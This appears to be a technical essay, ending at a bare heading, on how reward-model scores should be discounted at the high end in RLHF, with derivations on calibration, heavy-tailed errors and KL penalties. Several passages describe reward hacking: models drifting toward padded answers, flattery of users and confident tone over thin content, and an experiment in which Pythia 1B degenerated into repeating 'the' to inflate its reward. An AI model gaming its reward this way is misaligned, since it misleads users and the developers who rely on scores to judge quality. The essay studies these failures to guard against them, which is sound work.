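# Why gains in a reward model's score should count for less at the high end

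## Reward model scores and the case for discounting high ones

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers train it on judgements, from people or other AI systems, about which of two responses is better. They then use the scores to improve a language model, either by training it toward high-scoring responses or by filtering what it writes. The training approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: training a language model that can follow instructions, fitting a reward model to preference data, and then optimizing the language model against the reward model's scores.

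The reward model's score, or proxy score, stands in for true quality, which is how good the response is by the standard the developers had in mind and which nobody can compute directly. The optimizer usually treats all points of proxy score alike, so a rise from 8 to 9 counts as much as a rise from 1 to 2. Advocates of discounting argue that the rise from 8 to 9 should count for less, and that the optimizer should therefore use a function of the score that flattens toward the top.

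### How comparisons become scores

Asking annotators for a mark out of ten invites noise and inconsistent scales, so most preference data consist of pairs: one prompt, two responses, and a note of which response the annotator preferred. To get from pairs to scores, developers assume a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking from paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

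Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives it 73%, two points 88%, 4.6 points 99%, and 6.9 points 99.9%. The score difference, r(A) − r(B), equals the log-odds that A wins, log(P / (1 − P)).

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into a single number. For each pair, training lowers the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen response's lead grows. Under this loss, a lead of 4.6 points means that about 99 annotators in 100 would prefer the chosen response. But each response typically appears in only one comparison, so nobody observes that rate, and the network extrapolates the lead from other pairs with similar text.

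The formula also rests on assumptions about annotators. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state that every response has a definite utility, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's older model, which fits much the same choices with differently spaced scores. The spacing differs most at the top. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% win rate takes half as many points as going from 50% to 99% under Bradley–Terry, but only about a third as many under Thurstone's model. The size of a high score therefore depends partly on a modelling choice that ordinary preference data can hardly check.

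### What the numbers leave open

The formula uses only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, so adding 3 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, proves this as a proposition and gives it as a reason not to read a raw score as an absolute utility. Suppose two responses to a medical question score 2 and 5, and two responses to a coding question score −1 and 2. The scores in each pair differ by 3, so the higher-scoring response has the same predicted probability of winning in both. The comparisons don't establish that the medical response scoring 5 is better than the coding response scoring 2.

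That matters little while the optimizer uses the raw score, because a constant shift cancels, but it matters a great deal once the score is transformed nonlinearly. A curve that flattens above a score of 4 would discount the medical answer and leave the coding answer alone, though nothing in the data justifies the difference. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* and fix the problem by measuring each score relative to that of a reference response to the same prompt. Any proposal to discount high scores needs a reference point of this kind.

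The comparisons also don't record how much an improvement is worth. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two pairs of responses. In the first, the responses are identical except that one corrects an obvious spelling error. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Annotators would choose the better response nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so Bradley–Terry assigns both improvements about the same score difference. The score difference reflects how reliably people would agree on the better response, and they can agree completely even when the improvement is trivial.

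To measure value directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay for one response over another, across more than 25,000 pairs. A model fitted to the stated amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model fitted to the choices alone. Some of that gap was expected, because only the first model had trained on amounts of money. The result is still consistent with the logical point that preference data determine an order and, given the Bradley–Terry assumptions, log-odds, but not value.

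### Two ways to optimize against a score

The simpler method, best-of-n, samples n responses to a prompt, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the language model. Because it uses only the order of the scores, replacing every score with its square root or logarithm (where these exist) doesn't change which response wins. But its results depend heavily on the responses at the top of the range. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that with n = 64 the winner comes from the top 1% of responses about half the time, so a flaw confined to that 1% can determine what users receive while barely changing any average over all responses.

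The other method changes the language model by reinforcement learning. Left alone, the training would drift toward whatever text scores highest, however strange, so developers subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving the model's output distribution away from that of the base policy, the language model before this optimization. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

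E[u] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the base policy, u is the utility that the developer gives to a response's score, and β is the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average, over the responses π produces, of log(π(y) / π₀(y)). In standard practice u is simply the score.

This problem has an exact solution, and the whole question of discounting is easiest to see in it. Define a new distribution by multiplying the base policy's probability for each response y by exp(u(y)/β), and dividing by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one:

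π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(u(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s. Language model researchers largely rediscovered it. Real training only approximates the optimum. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) imitates it without any training by drawing 8,192 responses to each prompt from the base policy and weighting them by the exponential of their scores.

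For any two responses A and B, the optimum multiplies the base policy's odds of A over B by exp((u(A) − u(B))/β). When u is the score itself, a one-point lead multiplies the odds by the same factor whether the responses are poor or excellent. That factor is 2.7 with β = 1 and 7.4 with β = 0.5. Wang and colleagues give an example at the top of the scale, where one response would beat the reference response 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. If the reference is already good, a reader would hardly notice the difference between the two, and a learned scorer probably cannot detect it reliably. Yet with β = 1 the optimum multiplies the odds in favour of the slightly better one by about ten.

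Strong optimization with either method can lead to overoptimization, where the proxy score keeps climbing while true quality levels off or falls. It moves the language model toward text that was rare in the reward model's training data, which consisted of ordinary responses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how superficial correlates of quality come to dominate the score on such text. The familiar symptoms are padded answers, flattery of the user, and a confident tone over thin content. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model gets better at earning the score even on new prompts, but the score was the wrong target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the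 effect measurable by using a second, larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality.

### What a concave curve does

A concave curve here means one that always rises but gets less steep as the score increases. Suppose three responses have scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the developer counts them as 1, 1.6 and 1.8. The step from 1 to 2 now adds 0.6, and the step from 2 to 3 adds only 0.2. In the KL-penalized optimum with β = 1, these steps multiply the odds of the higher-scoring response over the lower-scoring one by 1.8 and 1.2, whereas the raw scores would multiply them by 2.7 both times. The best response still has the highest value, but it receives less of the probability than it would under the raw scores.

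Those numbers could come from measurement. Suppose careful graders assessed a large sample of responses and found that those with a score of 1 had an average true quality of 1, those with a score of 2 averaged 1.6, and those with a score of 3 averaged 1.8. The calibration curve is this relation, expected true quality as a function of the proxy score. Gui and colleagues write it as G(s) = E[R | S = s], where R is true quality and S is the score. A developer who has only the score to go on and wants the highest average true quality, net of the KL penalty, should set u equal to G.

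The calibration curve depends on which mixture of responses the graders judge, and training changes that mixture. At the exact optimum, a curve measured on the base policy still applies. The reweighting depends only on the score, so responses with equal scores keep the same proportions relative to one another. Actual reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this. It can favour some responses that score 3 over others with the same score, and a curve measured before training may then be too high.

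### Three arguments for the same shape

One reason to discount a high score is that it overstates quality. An employer who gives 200 applicants a one-hour test and hires the top scorer is selecting for luck with the questions as well as ability, so the new hire will probably do a little worse on a second test. Gao and colleagues describe the same effect for a score that equals true quality plus random noise, where part of the optimization goes into selecting the noise. This shortfall is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The argument supports correcting scores with the calibration curve, which gives the expected quality at each score and need not be concave. If every extra point of score brings half a point of quality, the curve is a straight line, and high scores overstate quality but gains at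 the high end need no extra discount. If quality falls at the very top, a concave curve that keeps rising is too mild a correction.

Even if a reward model's scores are accurate, further improvement can be worth little once a response is good enough. A commuter with a 9:00 meeting gains a lot from a train that arrives at 8:50 instead of 9:20, but almost nothing from one that arrives at 8:20 instead of 8:50. Many requests to a language model are like this, and Wang, Nagpal and colleagues base their concave curve, the logarithm of a sigmoid, on the idea of a good-enough response. Under this argument, the curve should bend near the point where responses become acceptable, which depends on the task and the user's needs. A short unit conversion reaches that point early, while a proof of an open conjecture may never reach it.

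The remaining reason is dislike of risk. Suppose a food bank can order from a supplier that will certainly deliver 1,000 meals or from one that is equally likely to deliver 2,200 or none. Suppose also that the need is so large that the 2,200th meal does as much good as the first. The second supplier delivers 1,100 meals on average, so a manager who chooses the first gives up 100 expected meals to avoid the chance of getting none. A concave curve leads to the same sort of choice among policies. With the values 1, 1.6 and 1.8 from above, a policy that always produces a response with a score of 2 is worth 1.6, while one that produces scores of 1 and 3 equally often is worth only 1.4, although both have an average score of 2. When dislike of risk is the reason for the curve, how sharply it should bend depends on the decision maker's attitude to bad outcomes, which data about the reward model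 can't determine.

Better preference data weaken only one of these three arguments, the argument that high scores overstate quality. If the score equalled true quality, the calibration curve would be a straight line with slope one, and the employer's problem would disappear. The commuter would still not care about arriving at 8:20, and the food bank would still face a gamble, because a language model's output varies from one sample to the next.

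The formula u(s) = E[v(R) | S = s] combines all three considerations. The spread of true quality R among responses with score s reflects the reward model's errors. In standard expected utility theory, which goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, the single function v represents both how much the decision maker values extra quality and how much risk they will tolerate. If v is a straight line, u is the calibration curve up to a change of units. If a developer makes v concave because users gain little from extra polish, the optimizer also becomes more risk-averse, so making v more concave for the sake of caution needs a separate justification.

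## Expected quality when the score's errors are normally distributed

How much a high score overstates quality depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes. The simplest assumption is that each score equals true quality plus random noise independent of quality. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses this model with normally distributed noise to define regressional Goodhart, the shortfall that comes from selecting for noise as well as quality.

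High scores overstate quality even if the score's errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose the average quality is 0. Responses that score 2 then have an average quality below 2. Some are responses of quality 1 scored a point too high, and others are responses of quality 3 scored a point too low. Quality 1 is closer to the average and therefore more common than quality 3, so more of these responses are overrated than underrated.

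### The size of the shortfall

Let R be true quality, with mean m, and let ε be the noise, with mean zero. The score is S = R + ε. If R and ε are independent and both follow normal distributions, then

E[R | S = s] = m + k · (s − m), where k = Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(ε))

The fraction k is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in quality. To prove the formula, let D = (R − m) − k(S − m), the difference between the actual quality and the formula's prediction. Its covariance with the score is Var(R) − k(Var(R) + Var(ε)), which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so D averages zero at every score, and the formula follows. Gao and colleagues prove the same result and show that it also holds approximately when the noise is not normal but stays within a narrow band.

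When m = 0 and both variances are 1, k is one half, so responses with scores of 2 and 4 have expected qualities of 1 and 2. If the error variance is 3, k drops to one quarter, and the expected qualities drop to 0.5 and 1. For scores below the mean, the correction is upward, so a score of −2 implies an expected quality of −1 when k is one half.

In best-of-n sampling, more error in the scores raises the winner's average score but lowers its average quality. Suppose a developer samples 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With no error, the winner's score and quality both average about 2.5. With an error variance of 1, its average score is about 3.5 and its average quality about 1.8. With an error variance of 3, its average score rises to about 5.0 and its average quality falls to about 1.3.

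### Why this discount leaves the curve straight

The calibration curve in this model is a straight line with slope k. With equal variances, a score of 2 overstates quality by one point on average and a score of 4 overstates it by two, but going from 3 to 4 adds as much expected quality as going from 0 to 1. Regression to the mean therefore gives no reason to make the curve concave.

In this model, true quality is as uncertain at high scores as at low ones. Among responses with the same score, its variance is always k · Var(ε). If quality and error each have a variance of 1, the standard deviation of true quality is about 0.7 at a score of 0 and also at a score of 4.

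A straight-line discount doesn't change the order of the responses, so best-of-n returns the same one. In KL-penalized training, the developer would set the utility to u(s) = m + k(s − m). The constant part cancels, and the optimum multiplies the base policy's probabilities by exp(ks/β). Optimizing the raw score with a KL coefficient of β/k gives the same policy. With k at one half and β = 1, a one-point lead multiplies the odds by 1.6 instead of 2.7 anywhere in the score's range.

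The correction can still make a large difference. With both variances equal to 1 and β = 1, optimizing the raw score raises average quality by 1 point, but the KL penalty is also 1, which cancels the gain. Optimizing half the score raises average quality by 0.5 with a penalty of 0.25, for a net gain of 0.25. A developer who tries several values of β and asks people to judge the outputs may already have made this correction without estimating k.

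One value of β can't suit every prompt, though, because Var(R), the variance in quality among the base policy's responses, depends on the prompt. If a user asks for the capital of France, nearly all the responses may be equally good, so most of the variation in scores is noise and k is close to zero. Responses to a request for a short story differ much more in quality, so k is larger. Ideally each prompt would have its own slope, but under these assumptions each prompt's curve would still be straight.

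### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts have studied a closely related problem in choosing among projects with uncertain payoffs. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even when every estimate is unbiased. In its simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85.

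Disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. It falls to 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and to 0.21 when they are two units apart. In the two-unit case, the decision maker picks the best option 92% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The original paper reported disappointments of 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error.

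The curse doesn't depend on normal distributions. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on the 2006 paper, gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its true value minus its estimate therefore can't exceed the same difference for the best option, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

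Smith and Winkler recommend replacing each estimate with a posterior mean. The decision maker starts with a prior, a distribution of how much such options are usually worth, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate each option's expected value given its estimate. Choosing by posterior means removes the average disappointment, because each posterior mean is the average true value of options with that estimate. Smith and Winkler call this method "disciplined skepticism". When quality and error are both normal, the posterior mean is m + k(s − m), the straight line given above.

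If all the estimates are equally noisy and the options share a prior, the remedy changes the quality the decision maker expects but not the option they choose. If some estimates are known to be noisier than others, it can change the choice too. Suppose two responses come from a population with a mean quality of 0 and a variance of 1. One has a score of 3 with an error variance of 3, so its expected quality is 0.75. The other has a score of 2 with an error variance of 1, so its expected quality is 1, making it the better choice. No rising function of the score alone, however concave, can rank the second response higher, because it doesn't account for the difference in noise.

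The remedy depends on the prior. The blog post points out that people who don't know much about the options tend to choose too wide a prior, which corrects the estimates too little and leaves some disappointment. Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, which treats the typical value of the options as itself uncertain. It pulls each estimate toward a blend of a general average and the average of the current estimates. For a reward model, the second average would be the mean score of the responses sampled for the same prompt.

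Manheim and Garrabrant write of regressional Goodhart that "it cannot be avoided". They are right that some quality is lost, since no transformation of the scores in the best-of-100 example would have found the response with a quality of 2.5. But a noisy score need not overstate quality. If a reward model's score is already a posterior mean, responses that score 4 have an average quality of 4, though individual responses vary. A model trained to predict quality ratings with the least squared error gets closer to this as its training data grow. Before applying k, a developer should therefore check whether the particular reward model's score equals quality plus independent noise. Otherwise, they may discount a score that training has already discounted.

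### When quality has a ceiling

The curve can bend if quality doesn't follow a normal distribution, even though the noise still does. By Bayes' rule, raising the score by a small amount δ multiplies the relative probability of each possible quality r by exp(rδ / Var(ε)). Higher qualities become more probable at the expense of lower ones. How far this moves the average depends on how widely the possible qualities are spread:

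slope of the calibration curve at s = Var(R | S = s) / Var(ε)

Gui and colleagues derive this identity for reward models. It also appears in *Entropic Time Schedulers for Generative Diffusion Models* (2025), where the task is to infer the original data from a noisy version. When quality is normally distributed, the variance on the right-hand side is the same at every score, so the curve is straight. When quality has a maximum, a very high score almost certainly means that the response's quality is close to that maximum, so the variance shrinks toward zero and the curve flattens. Gui and colleagues prove that expected quality approaches the maximum as the score rises.

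Take a maths problem where an answer is either right, with a quality of 1, or wrong, with a quality of 0. If half of the base policy's answers are right, then

P(right | S = s) = sigmoid((s − ½) / Var(ε))

With an error variance of 1, an answer with a score of 0.5 has a 50% chance of being right. Each further point of score raises that chance, to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so the first extra point adds 23 percentage points and the fourth only 3. In KL-penalized training with β = 1, that fourth point should multiply the odds of the model producing the answer by 1.03, whereas the raw score would multiply them by 2.7. A straight-line correction would be badly wrong here. The variance of quality is 0.25, so k is 0.2, and an answer with a score of 5 would get an expected quality of 1.4, although quality can't exceed 1.

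Below 50%, however, the logistic curve gets steeper as the score rises. Its slope is p(1 − p) / Var(ε), where p is the chance that the answer is right, and this is largest at p = 50%. Suppose only 5% of the base policy's answers to a hard problem are right. An answer with a score of 0.5 then has a 5% chance of being right, and the next three points raise it to 13%, 28% and 51%. The curve starts to flatten only at a score of about 3.4, and fewer than one answer in 1,000 scores that high. Over almost the whole range of scores the developer sees, each further point should therefore count for more than the one before. So a ceiling supports a concave curve on easy problems, but it can support a convex one on hard problems.

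*A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Expectation* (2021) shows that successive derivatives of a conditional mean are proportional to successive cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution's shape. With normal noise, the curvature at a given score has the same sign as the third cumulant of quality among responses with that score, which measures lopsidedness. The curve is concave where most of these responses are good but a few fail badly, and convex where most are poor but a few are excellent.

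A developer may even be able to estimate the curve without any quality ratings. Geneticists face a version of the optimizer's curse when they scan the genome for variants with large effects, because the variants that stand out tend to have overestimated effects. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes a correction based on Tweedie's formula. For a score with normal noise, the formula is

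E[R | S = s] = s + Var(ε) · (slope of log p at s)

where p(s) is the density of scores, which a developer can estimate from a histogram. On the right side of a typical histogram the density is falling, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the estimate. If the scores follow a normal distribution, log p is a parabola, its slope is a straight line, and so is the calibration curve. But the histogram alone can't reveal Var(ε). The estimate is also least reliable at the very top, where there are few scores to count.

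A ceiling in ratings may come from the rating scale rather than from quality itself. If graders can give at most 5 marks, average marks must level off near 5, even if some responses with full marks are far better than others. A developer who discounts high scores because of this levelling off could ignore real differences among excellent responses. Maths answers that are either right or wrong don't have this problem, because their quality does have a ceiling.

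### When errors multiply

Suppose a scorer estimates how many minutes a response will save the user, and its errors are proportional: it might be off by a factor of two on a two-minute task and on a two-hour one. The score is then quality times error, S = R · ε. If R and ε are independent and their logarithms follow normal distributions, the derivation from before applies to the logarithms. Converting back to minutes gives

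E[R | S = s] = C · s^k

Here k is the variance of log R divided by the sum of the variances of log R and log ε, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the score. Because k is less than 1, the curve is concave everywhere. If the two variances are equal, expected quality grows with the square root of the score, so the score has to quadruple for expected quality to double. If both variances are 1 and R and ε both have a median of 1, C is about 1.28, and raising the score from 1 to 2 adds about 0.53 minutes of expected quality, while raising it from 15 to 16 adds about 0.16. If log ε has three times the variance of log R, expected quality grows with the fourth root of the score, so the score has to be 16 times as high for expected quality to double.

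This is a good argument for concavity when the scorer estimates an amount, as a model trained on the stated payments in Whitfill and Slocum's data would. It less clearly applies to an ordinary reward model, because Bradley–Terry scores are differences in log-odds and can be negative, so they behave more like the logarithm of an amount than the amount itself. If such a score equals the logarithm of the estimated minutes saved, the expected number of minutes is C · exp(ks), which bends upward, even though the same errors produce a concave curve when the score is the estimated minutes themselves. A developer therefore needs to know how the score's units relate to the quality they care about before using proportional errors as a reason to discount high scores.

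With additive normal noise of constant size, expected quality can't fall as the score rises, whatever the distribution of quality. This is because the slope is a ratio of variances, which can't be negative. But Gao and colleagues saw expected quality fall in their overoptimization experiments. They concluded that either the noise violated the normal model's assumptions or something other than regressional Goodhart contributed to the fall.

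## Expected quality when errors have heavy tails or uneven size

Expected quality can fall as the score rises if extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution, or if the typical size of the error depends on how good the response is. In either case, expected quality can still appear to rise with the score over the range where a developer has plenty of data.

### Light and heavy tails

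The tail of a distribution is the chance of exceeding x, for large x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that the chance of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(tx), grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. Other distributions are light-tailed.

The normal distribution is light-tailed. The Laplace distribution, whose density falls off as e^(−|x|) on both sides of zero, is just barely light-tailed. Student's t-distribution is heavy-tailed. With 3 degrees of freedom, its chance of exceeding x falls only like 1/x³. If an error is already above 4, the chance that it is also above 5 is about 1% for the standard normal distribution, 37% for Laplace and 55% for Student-t. If an error is already above 20, the chance that it is also above 21 is practically zero for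 the normal distribution, still 37% for Laplace and 86% for Student-t.

A language model with a maximum response length can write only finitely many texts, so the scores of those texts can't, strictly speaking, be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat the scores as heavy-tailed if they reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well.

When two heavy-tailed quantities have an extremely large sum, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. If two strangers' incomes add up to $10 million, one of them probably earns almost all of it, whereas if their heights add up to 13 feet, both are probably about six and a half feet tall. Suppose two independent variables add up to 20. If both are standard normal, an even split of 10 and 10 is e^100 times as likely as 20 and 0. The two splits are equally likely if both variables are Laplace, and 20 and 0 is 77 times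 as likely as 10 and 10 if both are Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom. So when a heavy-tailed error produces an extreme score, the score usually reflects one extreme error on a response of ordinary quality.

### What an extreme score reveals

Take the maths problem again, where answers are right (quality 1) or wrong (quality 0) and the base policy gets half of them right. A wrong answer with a score of s has an error of s, and a right answer with the same score has an error of s − 1. If p is the density of the error, then

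P(right | S = s) / P(wrong | S = s) = p(s − 1) / p(s)

For errors with a scale of 1, this likelihood ratio is e^(s − ½) under the normal distribution and ((3 + s²) / (3 + (s − 1)²))² under Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom. Under Laplace it is e, about 2.7, for every score of 1 or more. The table gives the ratio and then the chance that the answer is right.

| Error | Score of 2 | Score of 6 | Score of 20 |
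|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.5, so 0.82 | 245, so 0.996 | 290 million, so 1.00 |
| Laplace | 2.7, so 0.73 | 2.7, so 0.73 | 2.7, so 0.73 |
| Student-t | 3.1, so 0.75 | 1.9, so 0.66 | 1.2, so 0.55 |

A score of 20 requires a huge error either way, 19 if the answer is right and 20 if it is wrong. Under the normal distribution, an error of 19 is 290 million times as likely as an error of 20, so the answer is almost certainly right. Under Student-t, the two errors are nearly equally likely, so the score gives almost no evidence about the answer, and the probability that it is right falls back toward the prior of 50%.

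Gui and colleagues prove that the pattern holds whenever quality has a lower and an upper limit and the error is independent of quality. The proof uses the slope of −log p, which measures how much less likely each extra unit of error is. For normal error the slope grows with the size of the error, so at extreme scores only the highest qualities remain plausible, and expected quality approaches its maximum. For Laplace error the slope is constant, and expected quality levels off between the average and the maximum. With a scale of 1, the probability of each quality r becomes proportional to e^r times its share of the base policy's responses. For Student-t error the slope shrinks to zero, and expected quality returns to the prior mean, the average quality of the base policy's responses. With ν degrees of freedom, expected quality at a high score s exceeds that mean by about (ν + 1) · Var(R)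 / s. In the maths example this is 1/s, or 0.05 at a score of 20.

The shape of the tail causes the decline, and the amount of noise matters much less. The Student-t error in the table has a variance of 3, against 1 for the normal error. With its variance reduced to 1, an answer that scores 2 has an 86% chance of being right, which is higher than under normal error, but an answer that scores 20 still has only a 55% chance. Under normal error with a variance of 3, an answer that scores 20 has a more than 99.8% chance of being right.

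### Why a concave curve may be too mild

Under Laplace error, the chance of a right answer climbs from 27% at a score of 0 to 73% at a score of 1 and then stays there, so points above 1 should get no credit. A concave curve that goes flat at 1 can do that. Under Student-t error, the chance peaks at 76% at a score of about 2.3 and then falls. A curve that never decreases can't match this, however concave it is, because it must value a score of 20 at least as highly as a score of 2.3. With a KL coefficient of β = 1, optimizing the raw score multiplies the odds of an answer scoring 20 over one scoring 2 by 66 million, while optimizing the calibrated chance of a right answer multiplies them by 0.82.

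Best-of-n sampling shows the same decline. Gui and colleagues calculate that n = 11 works best in this Student-t example, with the selected answer right about 73% of the time. That figure drops to 66% with n = 100, 58% with n = 1,000, and 54% with n = 10,000. The best n depends mainly on how heavy the tail is. It is 5 with one degree of freedom and 22 to 24 with five, and tripling the scale of the noise hardly changes it.

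They also simulated best-of-n with up to 512 samples, drawing quality from a uniform distribution. With Student-t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality rose and then fell as n grew, at all six noise levels they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at n = 512, although the theorem implies it must eventually fall.

A developer with graded responses can look for warning signs by plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above s, against s. If the curve keeps getting steeper, the errors behave like normally distributed ones. A straight line suggests that expected quality will level off, and a line that flattens suggests that it will return to the average.

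However, the plot can't rule out problems beyond the range of the data. Suppose 9,999 errors in 10,000 follow a standard normal distribution and the remaining one follows a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. An answer is right 98.6% of the time at a score of 5, 90% at 6, and 65% at 7. Fewer than one answer in a million scores above 6, so the reward model would look excellent in ordinary testing. Gui and colleagues prove that any heavy-tailed component, however small, eventually brings expected quality back to the average. They also prove that no test of best-of-n up to some budget can rule out a decline beyond that budget.

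Light tails don't guarantee a rising curve either. Suppose the error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, but the reward model also adds 3 points to a random tenth of answers because of an irrelevant formatting feature. An answer that scores 1 is then right 88% of the time. An answer that scores 3 is right only 12% of the time, because most answers with that score are wrong ones that got the bonus. An answer that scores 4 is again right 88% of the time. According to Gui and colleagues, independent error gives a rising curve for every possible distribution of quality only if the logarithm of the error's density is concave. That condition excludes all heavy-tailed errors, and also light-tailed errors with two humps, like the one in this example.

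### High scores at almost no KL cost

Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can fail completely as a safeguard when scores are heavy-tailed. No matter how high the target for the average proxy score or how small the limit on KL divergence, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

The policy is easy to construct. Choose a high threshold t, raise the probability of responses scoring above t to c/t for some constant c, and scale down all other responses to make room. The average score rises by at least about c, since a fraction c/t of the responses now score more than t. The KL divergence is roughly

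(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(S > t) )

The logarithm measures how rare the high scores were in the base policy. When the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the expression approaches zero as t rises.

Suppose the base policy's scores follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Raising the probability of a score above 1,000 to 1% lifts the average score by 15 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 from the base policy. Raising the probability of a score above 1 million to 0.001% gives the same gain with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. Raising that probability to 0.1% lifts the average by 1,500 points with a KL divergence of 0.033. If the scores were standard normal, a KL divergence of 0.15 could raise the average by at most 0.55 points.

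The result also applies to language models, because the score depends only on the finished text, and any distribution over finished texts can be produced by a policy that writes one token at a time.

Heavy-tailed scores alone don't determine what happens to true quality. But Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity can't change much if the policy's KL divergence from the base policy is small. If quality is light-tailed and errors make the scores heavy-tailed, there are policies with enormous proxy scores whose quality is no better than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", where "catastrophic" means only that the optimization hasn't improved quality. The argument doesn't require the error to be independent of quality.

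These theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. With heavy-tailed scores, the constant Z in the formula for the KL-penalized optimum is infinite for every β, so there is no optimal policy for training to approach. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with a fixed β, the score and the KL divergence would keep growing, and quality might grow with them.

They are more worried about training that adjusts the penalty to hold the KL divergence at a target. Suppose a policy already gets most of its average score from rare responses with huge errors. Training can make those errors even larger without exceeding the target by sacrificing some quality on ordinary responses, which lowers the average score only slightly. Applying a bounded function to each response's score would remove this incentive. Applying one to the policy's average score would make things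 worse, because once the average is high, little can be gained except by lowering the KL divergence, and a policy that hacks rarely but extremely can combine a high average score with a low KL divergence.

To see whether training could find such a policy, Kwa and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on a small language model, Pythia 1B. The proxy reward was an existing reward model's score, which stood in for true quality, plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with slightly too many uses of "the". By the end, it was repeating the word over and over, and the proxy reward had passed a billion. They note that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

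The outlook is much better when the error is independent of quality and its tail is lighter than every exponential. At the KL-penalized optimum, each response's probability is multiplied by

exp((R + ε)/β) = exp(R/β) · exp(ε/β)

Since R and ε are independent, the factor exp(ε/β) doesn't affect the distribution of quality. Average quality is the same as if the developer had optimized true quality with the same β, and the error only increases the KL divergence. In the earlier example, with both standard normal and β = 1, the error doubles the KL divergence from 0.5 to 1 for the same gain in quality. If quality has no upper limit, lowering β raises average quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues state this as a theorem for all light-tailed errors, but it needs the stricter condition given here. For example, with Laplace error of scale 1, which is light-tailed, Z is infinite whenever β is 1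 or less.

### Keeping everything above a threshold

Kwa and colleagues obtain similar results for a simpler kind of optimization, in which a developer keeps only the responses that score at least t. They assume that error and quality are independent, that the error is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed), and that the tail of quality is lighter than the tail of the error by somewhat more than a factor of t. Under these assumptions, the average quality of the remaining responses returns to the average for all responses as t rises.

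A response can clear a very high threshold through a very large error with ordinary quality, large error and large quality together, or very high quality alone. When the error is heavy-tailed, the first is far more likely than the second, and the third is rarer still because quality has a lighter tail. Nearly all responses that clear the threshold therefore have ordinary quality. Slightly higher quality also barely improves a response's chance of clearing the threshold, because the error's tail is almost flat that far out.

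If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential and quality has no upper limit, the survivors' average quality grows without limit instead. Laplace error gives an outcome between these two results. With standard normal quality and Laplace error of scale 1, the average levels off at 1.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical post with an earlier version of these proofs, shows that independence also prevents a score threshold from doing worse than random choice. For any fixed error, requiring a minimum score means requiring a minimum quality, which can't lower the average quality. This remains true after averaging over all errors.

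### When quality is heavy-tailed too

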